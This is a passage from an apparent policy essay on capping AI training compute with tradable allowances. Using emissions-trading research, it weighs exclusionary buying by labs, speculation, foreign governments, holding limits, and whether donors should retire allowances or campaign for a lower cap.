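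*Pollution and environmentalists' participation in emissions trading systems* (Asproudis and Gil-Moltó, 2014) describes a model in which an environmental group that buys allowances can lead firms to invest more in clean technology but also to produce more, so pollution may rise. A fixed cap would prevent a similar rise in compute use.

### Buyers who want something else

One lab might buy allowances to keep them from a rival. *Exclusionary manipulation of markets for pollution rights* (Misiolek and Elder, 1989) was the first paper to analyse this strategy, in which a large firm buys more permits than it otherwise would to raise its rivals' costs and take some of their customers.

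In the two-lab market, A could buy 30 allowances from B instead of 20. The price would rise to $40 million per allowance, and B would train with only 20 units. A would pay an extra $600 million and get $250 million of value from the 10 additional units, so the larger purchase makes sense if weakening B brings A more than $350 million of business. Total training would stay at 100 units, because A would use the allowances unless it lacked the chips to do so.

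Power companies may have done something similar for a different reason. *Market power in emission permit markets* (Hintermann, 2015) examines the EU's ten largest electricity producers in 2005–07. Most had to buy allowances, but a high price still benefited them because they passed it on to customers while getting many of their allowances free. Six at times held more allowances than they needed for the whole period. RWE and Vattenfall held more than even a very cautious forecast of their emissions would have justified. Hintermann thinks some firms probably manipulated the price but has no conclusive proof.

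Proving that a lab was trying to exclude a rival would be just as hard. Montero (2009), in *Market Power in Pollution Permit Markets*, doubts that the strategy would show up clearly in trading data. A dominant firm that restricts its own output to raise prices also needs fewer permits, which can hide the extra buying.

Speculators mostly don't change the total number of allowances available for use, because they plan to sell the ones they buy. Donors can also buy allowances from them between auctions. *Investors are buying pollution permits on secondary market* (Mulkern, 2026) describes daily trading of this kind in American carbon markets.

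A speculator with enough allowances could profit by retiring some of them, though. Suppose it bought allowances at $30 million each and retired 10, pushing the price to $35 million. It would come out ahead if it had started with more than 70 of the 100. If the labs were less responsive to price and the price rose to $50 million, more than 25 would be enough. Enron's traders did something comparable in California, where they engineered electricity shortages to raise prices, according to Transformer.

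A rival government could afford much larger purchases. A tenth of the allowances in the five-lab market would cost about $1.75 billion at the table's middle price, plus whatever its own buying added to the price. Rules against foreign money would make this harder, but Montero describes how a government can also influence a shared international market by, for example, taxing permit exports, which reduces supply and raises the price elsewhere. If the US and China shared a compute market, either could use such a tax to raise prices for the other's labs and present it as a way to fund research.

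Regulators often limit how many allowances one party may hold, as ICAP's *Market Oversight & Trading* explains. This works well against speculators, who don't need allowances for their own use, but less well against a leading lab. A limit of 75 would let lab A buy the 70 allowances it wants for ordinary reasons and stop it from reaching 80, but a regulator would have to know A's real needs to choose that number.

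### Would it be cheaper to campaign for a lower cap?

A government that cut the five-lab cap by 10% would remove as much training as a donor spending $1.75 billion on allowances. A $20 million campaign for that cut would therefore be better value than buying allowances if it had more than about a 1% chance of success. If the cut lasted three years, a chance of about 0.4% would be enough, because a donor would have to buy allowances again each year to match it.

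These odds seem achievable when the government is already revising the cap, but a campaign could fail completely. Retiring allowances is more predictable than campaigning if the law protects retirement, and a small donor can begin with one allowance. For anyone with millions to spend, campaigning looks like the better first choice. It could also lead to rules that make retirement effective, such as a ban on replacing retired allowances.

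Labs have different reasons to resist a lower cap than to resist a donor buying allowances. If the government gives out allowances free and then cuts the two-lab cap from 100 to 90, the labs lose $325 million of value between them. If a donor instead buys 10 allowances from them at $35 million each, they lose the same amount of training but receive $350 million. As a group they gain $25 million, although lab A loses $88 million and lab B gains $113 million.

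So the donor would be subsidising AI companies, which many supporters of a safety charity would dislike. If the government auctions all the allowances, the donor's money goes to the public instead. In that case, the labs lose $475 million whether the government lowers the cap or a donor retires the allowances.

Auctions also matter for an argument that letting citizens buy permits makes the cap safer from lobbying. *Citizen participation in pollution permit markets* (Malueg and Yates, 2006) compares citizens who lobby for fewer permits with citizens who buy and retire them. As the World Bank's *Permits and participation* summarises the result, the mere presence of citizens in the market gives industry less reason to lobby for too many permits.

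Suppose a donor is ready to buy any number of allowances at $30 million each. If the labs persuade the regulator to auction 10 more, the donor buys them all and the price doesn't fall, so the lobbying achieves nothing. But if the regulator gives the 10 extra allowances to the labs for free, they can sell them to the donor for $300 million. The donor's offer would then give them a reason to lobby harder.

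### Should money be able to lower a public limit?

Even if retiring allowances worked perfectly, people could still object that rich opponents of AI shouldn't be able to lower a cap that voters chose. A billionaire could prevent thousands of times as much training as an ordinary voter could, and people who might have benefited from the untrained models would have no say. The German experiments suggest that retirement would also reflect the views of better-educated people more than those of the general public.

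Smith takes the opposite view. Polluters can already buy permits, so excluding the people they harm lets only one side use money to influence how much pollution occurs. Letting those people buy permits gives them an "economic voice" after politicians have set the target. Outsiders also can't raise the limit, and a legal maximum doesn't guarantee that anyone will reach it.

This is a good answer for small purchases but a weaker one when one person can afford a large share of the cap. With retirement limited to 2% of the cap each year, outsiders could together spend about $350 million a year at the table's middle price and delay new models by about three days. Anyone who wanted a longer delay would have to persuade the legislature.
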